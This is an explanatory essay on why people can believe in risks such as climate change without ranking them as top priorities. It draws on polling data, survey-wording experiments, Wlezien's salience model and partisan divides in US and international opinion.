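# Believing in a Risk Without Making It a Priority: Public Opinion on Climate Change, Pandemics and AI

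## The difference between believing in a risk and ranking it first

People can believe a danger is real without wanting their government to deal with it before other problems. Opinion researchers measure belief in a risk and its priority with different questions, and for some large risks the results differ greatly. They have studied this difference longest for climate change, but pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same issue.

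Gallup, the American polling company, regularly asks US adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and researchers call this the most important problem question. In the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) found that 28% named an economic problem, 28% named the government or poor leadership, and 12% named immigration. Only 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change. Under 0.5% named the advancement of computers and technology, the category that would most naturally include answers about AI, and under 0.5% named cancer, diseases or viruses. Respondents could give more than one answer, and the percentages add up to 133%, but very few people mentioned any of these risks.

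Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. One percent of that sample is about a dozen people, so the difference between 1% and "under 0.5%" means very little. The table does show that all three subjects rank near the bottom, since none rose above 1% in any month from January to July. The share naming an economic problem changed much more, from 38% in August to 31% in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* page.

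Far more people express concern about climate change when an interviewer raises it than when they are asked to name their country's most important problem. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup carries out for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, covered more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories in 2025. The foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports that 75% of adults called climate change a very or somewhat serious threat to people in their country over the next 20 years, and 40% chose "very serious." In the same year, Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open question about their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) gives a median of 3% for the environment and climate change and 3% for health, against 23% for the economy and 10% for work. The two sets of countries differ, and a median of national figures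 is not a share of the world's adults, but neither point comes close to explaining the gap between 75% and 3%.

### Five terms and one voter

Part of the explanation is that "public opinion on climate change" covers several different things. *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys* (Kenny, Geese and colleagues, 2024) sorts the questions from more than 315 questionnaires into seven groups, from information and beliefs to political activism. The paper warns that findings may look contradictory because researchers treat different questions as interchangeable.

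Believing in a risk means accepting that it is real, regardless of how important one considers it. Worry is the emotional response to a risk, and surveys usually measure it by asking people how worried or concerned they are. Ruth, a hypothetical voter who rents an apartment in Phoenix, both believes and worries. She accepts that climate change is happening and will do harm, and each summer the heat makes her uneasy about the future. If a pollster asks, she says she is very worried.

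But when Gallup asks Ruth to name the country's most important problem, she thinks of her rent. Climate change has low salience for her, meaning it does not readily come to mind unprompted. If the pollster then reads out a dozen issues and asks which ones Congress should take up first, she puts climate change eighth. Its priority is the rank she gives it among issues competing for government action. She has never written to her representative about it or given money to a campaign, and she chooses candidates on other grounds. So she adds nothing to political demand, which is pressure on officials to act, through votes, contact, donations, protest or ballot measures.

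Ruth's answers are consistent with one another. A newspaper could truthfully report either that she is very worried about climate change or that it is not in her top five.

Believing in a risk takes more than believing the underlying facts. Kenny and colleagues point out that a person can accept that the planet is warming and still expect the effects to be mild, or even good for the local area. The term "salience" is more ambiguous, because political scientists often use it to mean importance in general and have often measured it with the "most important problem" survey question. Answers to that question can also vary with its wording.

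### From belief to policy

The terms fall into a rough order. A person believes in a risk, worries about it, gives it attention, ranks it high and presses officials to act, and officials then change policy. Egan and Mullin (2017), in *Climate Change*, a review of American polling, make a similar but shorter division into belief that climate change exists, concern about its consequences and demand for a policy response. Every link in the longer chain can break:

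- Belief to worry: people may accept a danger and feel little about it, because it seems far off or because, as van der Linden (2017), in *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*, observes of climate change, it is hard to experience directly.
- Worry to attention: daily troubles may keep a worry out of mind for months, and if the finite-pool-of-worry hypothesis is right, a new worry also shrinks the old ones.
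- Attention to priority: someone may think about a risk often and still judge another problem more urgent, or doubt that government can do much about this one.
- Priority to demand: people may rank an issue first and stay quiet, because they think few others agree or because, as the single-action-bias hypothesis has it, one small step has already relieved them.
- Demand to policy: officials may face real pressure and still not act, because the measures are costly or because a determined minority opposes them.

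There is good evidence that people misjudge how many others agree with them. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 49% of adults in high-income countries personally regard climate change as a very serious threat, but only 20% think most others in their country do. In the United States the gap is at least 40 percentage points. It is less certain that this misjudgment keeps people quiet. The foundation notes that correcting it raises support for climate policy in the short term, but that researchers have hardly tested how long any change in behavior lasts.

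Most people can believe in a risk while few press for action on it, even if no single step between belief and action loses most people. In a made-up example, 75% of adults believe in a risk, and 60% of those remaining continue at each of the next four steps. Then 45% worry, 27% pay attention, 16% make it a priority and just under 10% press for action. If an information campaign convinced everybody, and the new believers behaved like the old ones, the share pressing for action would rise to about 13%. Raising a single later step from 60% to 90% instead would increase it to nearly 15%, with no new believers. The real proportions are unknown and surely differ between risks, but the arithmetic is a reason not to assume that persuading more people a risk is real will be enough to produce demand for action.

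People can also reach the later steps without the earlier ones. Kenny and colleagues cite a Dutch survey from 2020 in which 78% of drivers said they sometimes left the car at home. Of those, 16% did it for the environment or the climate and 48% for the exercise. They also cite a survey on home energy efficiency in which a high proportion agreed that it would reduce emissions, but cheaper bills still ranked as the main benefit. People who hardly think about a risk may therefore support a government measure that reduces it.

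### Why a low rank can be reasonable

A sensible person can take a risk seriously and still put something else first. Respondents had to make a comparison, so the 1% need not reflect denial or thoughtlessness.

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien worked out the logic. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the importance of an issue to a person from the degree to which it is a problem, which he defines as the distance between what the person wants and what the person has. An important problem needs both, so he multiplies them:

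important problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|ˣ

Here *b* is the weight the person gives the issue (the weights across all issues sum to 1), *S* is what the person wants, *Q* is current policy or current conditions, and the exponent *x* lets large gaps between *S* and *Q* count more than proportionally. The most important problem is the issue with the highest product.

Suppose a voter cares more about the climate than Ruth does, and more than about any other issue. She gives it a weight of 0.4 and sees a gap of 0.5 between what she wants and what she has. With *x* set to 1, the product is 0.20. Living costs have a weight of 0.3, but prices have risen sharply and the gap is 0.9, so the product is 0.27. When Gallup asks her for the most important problem (MIP), she names living costs. If prices settle and that gap falls to 0.4, the product drops to 0.12 and she names the climate, although her views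 on it have not changed. In Wlezien's words, "Give us peace and we need to look elsewhere for our MIP."

He checked the idea against Gallup's American figures for 1973 to 2000. When the economy weakened, more people named economic problems and fewer named problems outside the economy and foreign affairs. Two indicators, one of economic conditions and one of how much Americans disliked Russia, accounted for about 68% of the variation in this residual category, though neither directly concerns the problems in it. The test is crude because it has only 28 annual observations and cannot separate the environment from crime and schools, which fall in the same category. Still, it is a good reason to ask what else was going wrong before treating a fall in an issue's rank as a fall in concern.

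Many people face other severe problems, such as being unable to pay this month's rent, and naming those first does not mean they are wrong about climate change. Gallup found that a median of 38% of people in low-income countries named the economy or the cost of basic needs such as food and shelter, against 21% in high-income countries. Where there is violent conflict, physical safety displaces most other answers. Worries about basic needs can also be common in wealthy countries. In Ireland, which has a well-documented housing crisis, 49% named affording the basics. Across countries, the tendency to name economic problems was almost unrelated to recent growth in national income (a correlation of 0.11) but more clearly related to whether people could live comfortably on their own household income (−0.43).

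People also differ in what they expect from government. A person may think a risk is grave but also believe that it is too late to do anything, or that new technology will solve it, and surveys regularly test for both views. Distrust could also lead people to give a risk lower priority, because someone who thinks the government is broken might reasonably want it repaired before it takes on a difficult job lasting decades. In Gallup's figures, 15% of people with confidence in none or only one of five national institutions name politics as their country's biggest problem, compared with 8% of those with confidence in four or five.

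This defense has a limit. Wlezien's gap is between what people want and what they have now, and a pandemic that has not started has not yet harmed anyone. There may be a gap between the preparations a country has made and those it needs, but few people are in a position to see it. Risks of this kind can therefore stay low on the list until the damage begins, even if each person's answer is reasonable. A low rank also does not show that people have little at stake. Lloyd's Register Foundation cites an estimate that climate change already does roughly five times as much damage to average welfare in poor countries as in rich ones, and basic needs most often come first in poor countries.

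### Why rank matters to officials

How people rank a risk matters because governments don't act on every danger that most people believe in. A legislature has limited working time, and a bill that most people like but few ask about can wait for years. Parties also tend to respond more to voters than to the public at large, as Kenny and colleagues note, so candidates would probably give the climate more attention if it became a main reason for people's votes.

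The design of elections adds to the difficulty. *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) identifies three reasons why competition between candidates may not bring policy on a particular issue into line with what citizens want. All three depend on each citizen having only one vote, cast for a candidate who will decide many issues. Suppose one candidate promises to hold down rents and opposes climate measures, while the other promises the reverse. Ruth wants both low rents and climate measures, but she cares more about rents, so she votes for the first. If most voters are like Ruth, that candidate wins easily despite opposing climate measures that most voters want.

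A ballot initiative lets citizens vote directly on a proposed law, separately from other issues. Ruth can then vote for the climate measure without giving up anything on rent, so it no longer matters that she ranks the climate eighth. Besley and Coate show that initiatives can bring policy closer to what citizens want in the cases they describe, with important caveats.

Bundling does less harm to an issue whose supporters put it first. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority (2024), describe "issue publics," minorities who care strongly about one subject and act politically on it. They are more likely to vote, donate, write letters and protest. In the United States, gun control and reform of legal immigration have majority support in polls, but small, highly motivated groups have repeatedly helped to stop both. So the 1% in Gallup's table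 may still matter. It corresponds to more than two million American adults, and their effect on officials depends a good deal on how many of them act on the problem they named.

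## How surveys measure priority, and why their answers differ

Gallup's 1% is one of several published measures of how high Americans rank climate change. Between September 2025 and July 2026, other pollsters reported 2%, 6%, 35%, 44% and 49%. These figures differ mostly because pollsters ask the question in different ways. Some ask people to name a problem in their own words, some ask them to choose from a list, and some ask them to rate each issue separately. Researchers also use forced trade-offs, in which people can have one thing only by giving up another.

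### Naming a problem unprompted

Coders sort the answers to an open question such as Gallup's into categories. The share of people who name an issue is a good measure of salience, because they had to think of the issue on the spot and judge it worth naming. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested by experiment whether such answers reflect people's important concerns and found that on balance they do.

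If few people name a problem in response to an open question, that is weak evidence that people don't care about it. Someone with six serious concerns will usually mention only one or two, and recent news makes some problems easier to recall. Open questions therefore tend to understate concern about slow-moving problems and overstate concern about those in the headlines.

Pollsters also get larger numbers when they group answers into broader categories. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, counts specific terms, and the most common, "inflation," came from only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (July 2026), 29% of registered voters gave answers grouped under the economy when asked which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional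 candidates discuss. That total includes 15% for the cost of living and 4% for taxes. No answer about the climate reached 4%, the cutoff for Pew's chart. Gallup's climate change category also includes pollution and the environment, so narrower coding could only lower its 1% figure.

### Choosing from a list

For the news outlet Puck, the polling firm Echelon Insights showed 1,004 likely voters 16 issues in random order and asked them to choose the biggest issue facing the country, then the second biggest. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports the share of voters who chose each issue as the biggest.

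A list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of, which tends to raise the share who choose listed issues and lower the share who name unlisted ones. The result also depends on how finely the pollster divides a subject. Echelon listed the cost of living (29%), jobs and the economy (9%) and taxes (1%) separately, and a single economic option might have drawn close to 39%.

People who choose the same option may mean different things by it. Echelon found that 30% of voters picked political corruption as their first or second choice, and asked them what kind they had in mind. Of them, 39% said corruption within the Trump administration, 20% said self-enriching politicians in general, and 9% said the influence of wealthy elites and corporations.

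Researchers have long studied how question format affects answers about very large dangers. Later researchers cite *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) as evidence that changing the format of the "most important problem" question changes the answers. Nuclear war is a good test case because a person can dread it without thinking of it as a problem the country has today.

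Small changes in procedure can also distort a trend. YouGov, another polling company, used to ask people to rate each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since June 2025 it has shown everyone the full list. The new procedure is one possible reason for any jump in an issue's line on a YouGov chart that summer.

### Rating issues one at a time

When people rate issues separately, the result is the share who agree that an issue matters a great deal. That share overstates the issue's priority because people can call as many issues as they like "very important."

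*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), a joint survey by climate communication centers at Yale and George Mason universities, asked 990 registered voters in November 2025 how important each of 25 issues would be to their vote in the 2026 congressional elections. Global warming ranked 24th, with 35% calling it very important. At least 35% said the same about each of the 23 issues above it, so voters on average called at least eight issues very important.

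People also choose many issues when the format is simpler. For *Voter priorities before 2026* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults in September 2025 to tick every issue they consider when voting. The average person ticked more than three of the six listed. Wlezien concluded from his own earlier work that asking people to rate issues from "very important" to "not important at all" gives "almost no basis for distinction at all."

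Answers also depend on which kind of importance a survey asks about. Stanford University's *Question Wording* includes a question, used with some gaps from 1997 to 2024, about how important global warming is "to you personally." Yale and George Mason ask how important it is to a person's vote and, separately, how high a priority it should be for the president and Congress. Answers to these last two questions can differ because a voter may want Congress to act on an issue that doesn't influence her vote.

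### Forcing a trade-off

The simplest trade-off is a choice between two options. In the July poll for Puck, Echelon asked which of two bills voters would rather see become law if Congress could pass only one that year. One would increase the supply of housing, and the other would require proof of citizenship to register to vote and photo identification to cast a ballot. The housing bill won by 45% to 41%. But when Echelon asked about an election bill with the same requirements on its own, 57% favored it. So a bill that most voters supported came second when choosing it meant giving up another. The 41% depends on the alternative, and would have been higher against a less popular bill.

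A conjoint experiment extends this to many features at once. Respondents choose between two imaginary candidates, described by their party, experience and positions on several issues, and then repeat this with new pairs. A computer sets each feature at random, so candidates who support climate measures do not differ systematically from the others in other ways. Suppose they win 54% of their contests, and candidates who oppose climate measures win 46%. Supporting the measures rather than opposing them then raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points. If supporting limits on rent raises it by 20 points, rent counts for more than climate in these voters' choices, at least for the particular policies in the experiment.

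In conjoint experiments, respondents choose between candidates and never have to report their own priorities, which they may not know. But the results are averages. If half the voters strongly favor a measure and the other half oppose it equally strongly, its average effect is zero even though it may decide everyone's choice. Researchers also tell respondents each candidate's climate position, which real voters may never learn, so these experiments probably overstate the electoral effect of issues that campaigns rarely mention.

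### Climate change by each measure

| What people did | Source and date | Share for climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Named the country's most important problem in their own words | Gallup, adults, July 2026 | 1% |
| Chose it as the biggest of 16 issues | Puck, likely voters, July 2026 | 2% |
| Chose it as the biggest or second biggest | Puck, likely voters, July 2026 | 6% |
| Chose it as the most important of the issues they had rated highest | Yale and George Mason, registered voters, November 2025 | 1% |
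| Called it "very important" to their vote | Yale and George Mason, registered voters, November 2025 | 35% |
| Ticked it as something they consider when voting | Verasight, adults, September 2025 | 44% |
| Wanted it to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress | Yale and George Mason, registered voters, November 2025 | 49% |
| Preferred a candidate who supports action on it | Yale and George Mason, registered voters, November 2025 | 59% |

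The pollsters interviewed different groups, and Yale and George Mason asked about global warming alone, while the others included the environment. These differences explain little of the range, because Yale and George Mason got both the 59% and one of the 1% figures from the same 990 voters.

Ruth, the voter in Phoenix, could have given answers that fit this whole pattern. She would prefer a candidate who supports climate action, thinks Congress should make it a high priority and calls it very important to her vote, as she does nine other issues. That puts her in the 59%, the 49% and the 35%. When she has to choose, she picks the cost of living first and healthcare second, so she isn't counted in the 6%, the 2% or either of the 1% figures.

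Competition from other issues would have reduced the 35% in any case, but the fall to 1% is larger than competition alone would produce. Competition would have been greatest if everyone in the 35% had rated all 25 issues very important. If they had then picked one at random, global warming would have received 1.4%. With a more realistic 12 issues each, it would have received about 3%. The 1% is only about ten people, so the comparison is rough, but even voters who call global warming very important seem unusually unlikely to pick it over other issues they rate the same way.

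Global warming's rank is less informative. It comes 24th of 25 issues by rating and 17th by single choice, but that difference may not reflect a higher priority. Five issues, led by protecting democracy (18%) and the cost of living (16%), took 58% of the single choices. The other 20 averaged about 2% each, so a handful of respondents could move any of them several places.

### Asking about the world's future

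Gallup's wording may reduce how often people name climate change, because it is limited to problems facing "this country today." Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested this with three experiments in the fall of 2009, when the American economy was in serious trouble. In the first, 906 adults from a national random sample each received one of four open-ended questions, assigned at random.

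| Problem that people had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The country's most important, today | 49% | 1% |
| The world's most important, today | 32% | 7% |
| The world's most important, in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The world's most serious in the future, "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

With the last wording, more people named global warming or the environment than any other problem. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults found a similar difference, with 2% giving that answer to the traditional question and 21% to the new one. The third experiment tested 12 wordings on 3,486 online volunteers to find out which words mattered. Asking about the world instead of the country added about 10 percentage points, and asking about the future instead of today added 6. The phrase about nothing being done added only 2, and replacing "important"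 with "serious" made no difference.

Respondents were randomly assigned to different wordings, so the wording must have caused the differences, but it is less clear what those differences mean. Yeager and colleagues conclude that Americans attach more significance to global warming than the traditional question reveals, and they recommend asking both questions. They also report that 76% wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into serious future problems. But respondents could give this rating without saying what the government should do less of, and the rating covered future problems in general. Only 24% of the people who wanted this much effort had named global warming or the environment.

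The new question seems to measure belief more than priority, because it does not ask what the government should deal with first. Some long-range dangers also still score low with this wording. Disease never rose above 1% in the first experiment, although a swine flu pandemic was under way, and nuclear weapons never rose above 3%.

### A problem is not the same as an important issue

Wlezien found that an issue can gain or lose mentions while its importance to people stays the same, a problem that better wording would not remove. This seems to happen a lot in his American data. When an index of leading economic indicators worsened by one point, economic answers rose by about 1.4 percentage points, while answers about foreign affairs fell by 0.5 points and all other answers by 1.0, roughly canceling the gain. Economic conditions and Americans' dislike of Russia together explained about 73%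 of the variation in economic answers and just under 60% in answers about foreign affairs. Changes in how much people cared could account for only the rest, some of which is sampling error.

Wlezien then used defense spending to test whether more people name defense when they care more about it. If so, Congress should follow public opinion on defense more closely in those years, and the public should react more to changes in spending. For 1973 to 1994, the raw number of people naming defense did not help predict either response. After he removed the part of that number that economic conditions and dislike of Russia could explain, he found a hint of the expected effect on Congress (p = 0.07), but a borderline result from about two decades of annual data is weak support.

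The measure can also miss issues that voters care about when conditions are good. If the environment is clean, for example, few people may name it as a problem, even if voters would be very angry to see it get worse.

Asking for the most important *issue* instead of the most important problem produces "strikingly similar" answers, according to *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011). The issue question may be slightly better, but it still mostly captures how bad people think conditions are. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) points out that some people may name the issue that matters most to them, and others the one they think tops the national agenda. In the 2005 British Election Study, people often named issues that were prominent in the campaign without being particularly knowledgeable about them.

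### Which measure predicts behavior

People's ratings of how important an issue is to them have predicted their votes poorly. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined new questions in the 1979 pilot and the 1980 National Election Study, in which Americans stated how important various issues were to them. Niemi and Bartels found that voters gave the issues they called important no more weight than other issues when judging the candidates. This evidence comes from a single election more than 40 years ago, but political scientists still have no generally accepted measure of importance. As Good Authority notes, some of them doubt that people's own statements predict their votes well.

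Forced trade-offs are probably the best measure of how much an issue matters to people's votes, because respondents make choices that resemble the one on a ballot. What people say they would do is less reliable. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 28% said they would vote only for a congressional candidate who supports more renewable energy. Many of them already favor the party whose candidates usually take that position, so keeping the promise may never require them to change their vote.

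Open and single-choice questions show which issues are most on people's minds, and therefore which ones a campaign can raise without much explanation. Ratings and tick-all lists mainly show that people agree an issue matters, but they are still useful for tracking one issue over time or comparing groups, as long as the wording stays the same.

None of these measures captures political action between elections, which is better measured by asking people what they have done. Yale and George Mason found that 10% of registered voters said they had contacted officials in the past year to urge action on global warming, and 13% said they had given money to an organization working on it. People may exaggerate, but the share who reported contacting an official is about ten times the 1% who chose global warming as their most important voting issue. The 1% therefore probably understates how many people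 pressure officials over the climate.

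## Climate change: accepted by majorities, named by few

Most Americans believe that the planet is warming, and most worry about it. In April 2026, Yale and George Mason surveyed 1,068 adults and found that 68% think global warming is happening, 16% think it isn't, and 16% don't know. The share who think it is happening rises to 78% when it includes undecided people who lean that way. YouGov (2026) found in February that 81% think the climate is changing, whatever the cause. In March, 61% said the effects have already begun, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

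Polls differ more on how many Americans blame human activity for climate change. The lowest figure comes from the Pew Research Center report *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026).

| Pollster, 2026 | Human activity | Other or natural causes | Human share of those two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 64% | 33% | 66% |
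| Yale and George Mason, April | 59% | 27% | 69% |
| YouGov, February | 59% | 22% | 73% |
| Kennedy and Pula, March | 48% | 22% | 69% |

Pew's 48% is low mainly because 12% of its respondents said there is no solid evidence of warming and 17% said they weren't sure, whereas only 3% of Gallup's respondents chose neither cause. In all four polls, between two-thirds and three-quarters of people who pick a cause pick human activity. Pew's figure has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016, despite heat waves, campaigns and changes of government.

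Worry about climate change is close to its highest recorded level. In Gallup's poll, 44% worry "a great deal" and another 22% "a fair amount." The share who worry a great deal was 25% in 2011 and has never risen above 46%. Yale and George Mason also found that 66% are at least somewhat worried, but only 29% are very worried.

Global warming nevertheless ranks near the bottom of voters' issues. In Yale and George Mason's *Politics & Global Warming, April 2022* (2022), it came 24th of 29, with 39% of registered voters calling it very important to their vote. In November 2025 it came 24th of 25, with 35%, but the lists differ, so the two ranks are not strictly comparable. The share of voters choosing it as their single top issue is better evidence of a decline. That share fell from 4% in 2022, when global warming ranked tenth on this measure, to 1% in 2025. The drop, from about 36 respondents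 to about 10, is more than chance would usually produce. Worry did not fall with it, since Gallup has found at least 39% worrying a great deal in every year of the past decade.

Other polls show different recent trends. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, people chose three issues from a list. Climate change was chosen by 26.4% in 2024 and 14.5% in 2026, though the list seems to have changed between those years. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which covers likely voters in closely fought districts, the share who wanted Congress to make climate and the environment a top priority rose from 3% in February 2025 to 9% in May 2026. Part of that rise probably comes from people giving more answers, because most other issues gained too, but climate's share of all answers still roughly doubled. Climate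 remains far behind inflation in both polls.

### Two publics in one average

In November 2025, 65% of liberal Democrats called global warming very important to their vote, compared with 4% of conservative Republicans. The national figure of 35% describes neither group well and doesn't show that the division between them has grown. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* (2026), which republishes a George Mason summary, gives the change for each group since 2014. Subtracting those changes gives the 2014 column below.

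| Registered voters who call global warming "very important" to their vote | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 35% |
| Liberal Democrats | 53% | 65% |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 47% | 56% |
| Liberal and moderate Republicans | 18% | 15% |
| Conservative Republicans | 8% | 4% |

The overall share rose to 43% before the 2020 presidential election, then fell to 39% in 2022 and 2024. Liberal Democrats account for some of the later decline. Their share was 74% in 2022 and 70% in 2024 (Leiserowitz, Maibach, Carman and colleagues, 2024), and it later fell to 65%.

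The parties have also moved further apart on what causes warming. In 2001, Gallup found that 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed it on pollution from human activity. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, widening the gap from 20 points to 62. Republicans have also become less worried, with only 6% now worrying a great deal, the lowest share Gallup has recorded for them.

A lack of education does not explain Republican doubt about human-caused warming. Kennedy and Pula found that 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree say warming is mostly due to human activity, compared with 63% of Democrats who have no more than a high school diploma. Among Republicans, the share is about 20% at every level of education, and the most educated are the most likely to attribute warming to natural patterns (48%). More schooling seems to bring people closer to the common view in their party, whether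 or not climate scientists share it. Age makes more difference than education among Republicans. Of those under 30, 39% blame human activity and 48% say the federal government is doing too little about climate change. Among those 65 and older, 8% blame human activity.

According to the George Mason summary, 41% of voters with household incomes below $50,000 and 53% of Black voters call global warming very important to their vote. Both figures are above the average, so concern about climate is not limited mainly to the well-off.

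Party explains much of the 35% but little of the 1%. In 2025, only 3% of liberal Democrats chose global warming as their single most important issue, down from 8% in 2022. Even if every voter had answered as they did in 2025, it would have been the top issue for very few. Since 2022, protecting democracy has become the leading issue for Democrats as a whole, with 30% choosing it. This shift could mean that one worry crowded out another, or simply that the threat to democracy came to look worse.

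### The same pattern in other countries

Climate also ranks low outside the United States. In Gallup's study of 107 countries, a median of 3% named the environment or climate change, and the economy was the most frequently named problem in 71 countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*. Axios also reports that politics came first in only nine countries, including the United States. If quarrels between American parties were the main reason for climate's low rank, it should have done much better elsewhere, but in most countries it did not.

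The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey found in 2025 that 85% of EU citizens consider climate change a serious problem. Crawley, Coffé and Chapman, in *Climate Belief and Issue Salience* (2022), treat belief and salience in the EU as separate dimensions of public opinion. On that view, nearly everyone in a country may believe in climate change without many people naming it as a leading issue, and researchers have to explain the two separately.

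Some people may name other problems because they think their country is handling climate change. Gallup's *World More Satisfied With Efforts to Preserve Environment* (2026) reports that a median of 57% of adults across 140 countries were satisfied with their country's efforts in 2025, up from 49% in 2022 and the highest in 20 years. By Wlezien's reasoning, that satisfaction should make people less likely to call the environment a problem. But Gallup asked about the environment in general, so respondents could be satisfied and still think their government neglects the climate. The explanation also fits the United States poorly, since 60% of Americans told Pew that the federal government is doing too little about climate change.

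### Testing the explanations

Many people expect climate change to harm others more than themselves. In the April 2026 survey, 68% of Americans expected global warming to do at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations, and 62% expected the same for people in developing countries. The share was 58% for people in the United States, 51% for their own community and 45% for themselves.

Despite that clear gradient, 45% still expect global warming to harm them personally. Even if everyone who picks global warming as their top voting issue also expects to be harmed by it, they would make up only about one in 45 of those who expect harm. The share of Americans who told Gallup that global warming would threaten their way of life in their lifetime rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2026. Yet only 1% named global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem in July 2026,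 the same share as in Yeager and colleagues' 2009 experiment.

Distance may matter more for worry. Gallup notes that in 2012, 2016 and 2017, when solid majorities reported an unusually warm winter, the share worrying a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. Three winters are limited evidence, and American politics also changed a good deal in 2016 and 2017. Partisanship also shapes how people interpret their own experience. Kennedy and Pula found that 85% of Democrats but only 49% of Republicans think extreme weather has become more frequent, with a large party gap in every region of the country.

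Most voters don't say they expect climate policy to be expensive, so expected cost may not explain why they believe climate change is a risk but give it low priority. In Yale and George Mason's spring 2026 survey of registered voters, 33% thought that policies to move from fossil fuels to clean energy would make electricity cheaper, and 24% thought they would make no difference. More voters (67%) said that warming itself is affecting the cost of living in the United States, and 66% said it is raising their utility bills.

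These answers don't rule out cost, because people may expect burdens of other kinds. Of the Americans who told Pew that climate change is doing at least some harm to the country, half thought it extremely or very likely that major changes to everyday life will be needed within 30 years. Only 20% thought it that likely that new technology will solve most of the problems. People may also support policies that conflict with each other. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 65% of voters supported moving the economy to 100% clean energy by 2050, and 53% supported more offshore drilling for oil and gas.

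Cost probably matters most as a rival problem. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found shortly before the midterms that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. The comparable figure for global warming, from a different survey 11 months earlier, was 35%. In April 2026, 84% of voters said the price of gasoline was affecting their family's budget. Someone who blames warming for part of her grocery bill will still tend to call the problem "prices," and a pollster will then count her under the economy. Edward Maibach, who directs the George Mason center, likewise told Planet Detroit (2025) that people who worry about the climate don't vote on it because they have many other worries. He added that environmentally minded voters have a poor record of turning out.

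People have little reason to prioritize a problem they think nobody will solve. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that only 35% of Americans expect governments to succeed in preventing climate change's worst effects. About six in ten told Pew that the world's countries, including the United States, will not do enough to avoid those effects. Among Democrats, that share rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026.

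The timing fits, since Democrats grew more pessimistic over roughly the same years in which liberal Democrats became less likely to call global warming very important. The share of voters who were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what the federal government does about global warming also fell, from 44% in November 2025 to 37% in April 2026. But Donald Trump returned to office during those years and began to reverse climate policy, which could have both made Democrats gloomier about the climate and given them more urgent things to worry about. A comparison between groups also counts against the explanation. Liberal Democrats are the most confident that they can influence what governments do, and conservative Republicans the least, but few conservative Republicans want action in the first place, so their lack of confidence is unlikely to be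 what holds them back. The kind of doubt also matters, because someone who thinks governments *cannot* stop the damage may give up, while someone who thinks they *will not* may press them harder.

**Seeing climate as a private matter.** The Environmental Voter Project, an American advocacy group, surveyed 3,250 adults in July 2025. It found that 49% called addressing climate change extremely or very important, compared with 42% for reforming immigration. The group also asked what solutions came to mind. Most answers were political for gun violence (93%), abortion (62%) and immigration (62%), but not for climate change. People who associate climate change with recycling or with what they drive could care about it a great deal and never think of it when a pollster asks about Congress. This would help explain why an issue can rate high in importance but rank low among people's reasons for voting.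 However, the group exists to turn environmentalists into voters, and the link it proposes still needs to be tested directly.

**Underestimating how many others care.** *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, 2024) is the largest study of how far people underestimate others' support for climate action, covering almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of them, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but the average guess was that 43% of others in their country would do the same. People underestimated the true share in every country.

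*Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) looked at the same mistake between groups in Ireland. It asked 467 farmers and 1,200 other people how worried they were about climate change and how willing they were to act on it, then had them estimate the answers of farmers and of the public. Both groups were worried and willing to act. Every group underestimated the public's worry and willingness, and everyone except farmers underestimated farmers' too. Rural people who don't farm judged farmers no more accurately than city dwellers did.

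The Irish researchers found a second, stronger bias, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The more worried and willing people were, the more worried and willing they thought everyone else was. This complicates the usual account, in which people hold back because they think they are alone. Some people may assume that nobody cares because they care little themselves, and telling them the true figure would not necessarily change their own priorities.

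Misperception is therefore well documented, but it is a weak explanation for climate's low rank, because people answering a survey in private can name climate change whatever they think their neighbors believe. Misperception could more plausibly explain why people say so little about the subject in public. In April 2026, 69% of Americans said they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, and only 17% heard people they know talk about it at least once a month. This silence would also sustain the misperception, since people who never hear the subject mentioned tend to conclude that others don't care. News coverage does less to correct that impression than it did, because the share who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month has dropped from 57% at its peak to 39%.

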